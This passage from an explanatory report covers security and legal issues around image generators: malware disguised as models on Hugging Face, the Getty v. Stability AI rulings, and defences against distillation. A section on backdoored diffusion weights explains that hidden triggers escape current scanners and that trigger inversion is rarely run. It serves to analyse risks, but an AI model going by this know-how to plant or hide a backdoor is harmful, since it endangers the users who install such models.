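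Some malicious uploads may come from researchers testing the platform. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged around 100 models, about a fifth of which could give an outsider remote access to the user's computer, and that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. ReversingLabs found two more, which its analyst thought looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files named as LoRA weights that searched the user's computer and contacted outside servers when loaded. The repository was called "test-lora-weights", which leaves its purpose unclear.

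In one of two plainly criminal cases, a copy of an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter became the top trending repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a script, supplied with the model, that installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-like patterns.

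The other case involved image generation. According to the US Department of Justice, Ryan Kramer posted a program in early 2024 that was presented as an AI art generator but gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. One victim was a Disney employee. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* links the attack to ComfyUI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. Neither attacker needed to change a model's weights. Vectra AI cites the Privacy Filter case as a sign that data poisoning is no longer theoretical, but that case involved no poisoned data.

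### Backdoored weights and the value of silence

None of these incidents involved an image generator whose weights hid a trigger. How much this absence means depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed. If p is the probability, before looking, that such attacks are going on, and d is the chance that they would have come to light, then after hearing nothing the probability is

$$P(\text{attacks} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

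Suppose that p, the initial probability that an attack has occurred, is 50% (the numbers here are invented). If nine in ten attacks would become publicly known, the absence of reports lowers this probability to 9%. If only one in twenty would, the probability falls only to 49%.

For malware, d is fairly high, because several companies scan for it and victims lose money. It is probably low for backdoored weights. Scanners for malicious code don't detect backdoors in numerical weights, and the safetensors format prevents pickle attacks but can still store a backdoored denoiser. Detection methods such as trigger inversion exist, but there is little sign that any platform runs them on uploads.

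A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that they make little money. The attacker has to get the trigger into someone else's system and then profit from the image it produces. Anyone who can persuade thousands of strangers to download a model can include a password stealer in the download and profit the same day. This reasoning doesn't cover attackers with other motives, such as embarrassing a company or getting past a content filter, who may also be harder to catch.

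### What courts have used instead of membership tests

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency accused the company behind Stable Diffusion of taking 12 million pictures from its website for training. Łapacz and colleagues cite the case as an example of the need for reliable tests of dataset use. But according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying pictures from Getty's library during training, which is the kind of fact a membership test is meant to establish. The parties argued about where the copying had happened, because UK copyright law applies only to copying in the UK.

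A membership score does not show where a model was trained. To establish that, Getty had to rely on documents and witnesses from Stability, which had kept few records. Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on cloud servers outside the UK, and Getty dropped its claim over training at the end of the trial. The High Court ruled on the remaining claims in November 2025.

| Getty's complaint | Result |
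|---|---|
| Stability copied its pictures during training | dropped |
| Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its pictures | dropped; Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue |
| Infringement of its database right | fell away with the dropped claims |
| The model itself is an infringing copy, brought into the UK | rejected |
| Some outputs carried Getty's watermark | upheld in part, as trade mark infringement |

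On the fourth complaint, the judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article" in law, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she found that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, whose researchers extracted roughly 100 training images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the judge was ruling on Getty's works and those images may not have included any.

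The judgment therefore settles less about training than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge added wording to her order to make clear that the court had not decided the withdrawn training claim. She allowed Getty to appeal on the fourth complaint. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons expects the Court of Appeal's answer to leave other questions open too. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place.

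A model draws a watermark because it appeared on a large number of training pictures, so the watermarks in this case are evidence that the model was trained on pictures from Getty's collection, though they don't identify any single picture. They work much like the logos that Jang and colleagues planted, and using them requires neither the model's weights nor a set of non-members. This kind of evidence helps only owners who mark their pictures visibly and in the same way. The judge could not determine that the trade mark infringements were widespread.

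Other claimants can start from the public lists of training data. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, which anyone can search through Spawning's site Have I Been Trained. Liang and You mention *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a 2023 suit by artists, among the disputes in which people have hoped to use membership inference. In a later suit, the photography company Evox accuses Stability, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Searching an index could support a count like this, but existing tests of single images on a large model couldn't.

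An index records only a picture's address. By the time a developer tries to download the picture, it may have changed or disappeared, or it may fail the developer's filters. This weakness also makes poisoning possible. To prove that a particular picture went into a particular model, the owner still needs the developer's records or an admission like Stability's.

It is unclear whether any court has relied on membership inference against an image generator. The tests would be most useful for models whose developers disclose no training data, but outsiders have the least access to these models and no examples confirmed to be in the training data. A claimant in such a case would probably do better to ask the court to order the developer to disclose the data.

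### Terms of service and reports of distillation

Providers first try to prevent copying by contract. According to Wang and colleagues, who designed the RAPID defence, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI prohibit reverse engineering, building competing services and training rival models. Such terms give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they may not bind someone who never opened an account and instead collects the pictures that customers post online, often with the prompts.

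Wang and colleagues also cite recent reports in which providers describe distillation through their interfaces as an operational risk. In their example, Anthropic runs a detector on requests to its language model Claude Fable 5. When the detector flags a request as attempted distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The suspected copier then collects weaker training data, and a customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

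An image service could copy this arrangement by sending suspicious requests to a smaller generator, though they would probably be harder to recognise than suspicious requests to a language model. Someone distilling a language model may have to ask for unusual things, such as long worked solutions to thousands of exam problems, whereas someone copying an image generator can send the same prompts as everyone else. Wang and colleagues think it is hard to tell such a customer from an ordinary one unless the copying is on an industrial scale.

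Competitors may also have less to gain from copying a closed image model, because strong open ones already exist and the copies in Wang and colleagues' experiments were mostly worse than the model they started from. That could be why there seems to be no well-documented case of a company copying a commercial image generator through its outputs.

Someone who copies a model can keep the copy on their own servers, and a model that resembles a rival's may simply have learned from similar pictures. A provider that discovers the copying may prefer to quietly close the accounts responsible, since a public accusation would lead people to ask about its own training data.
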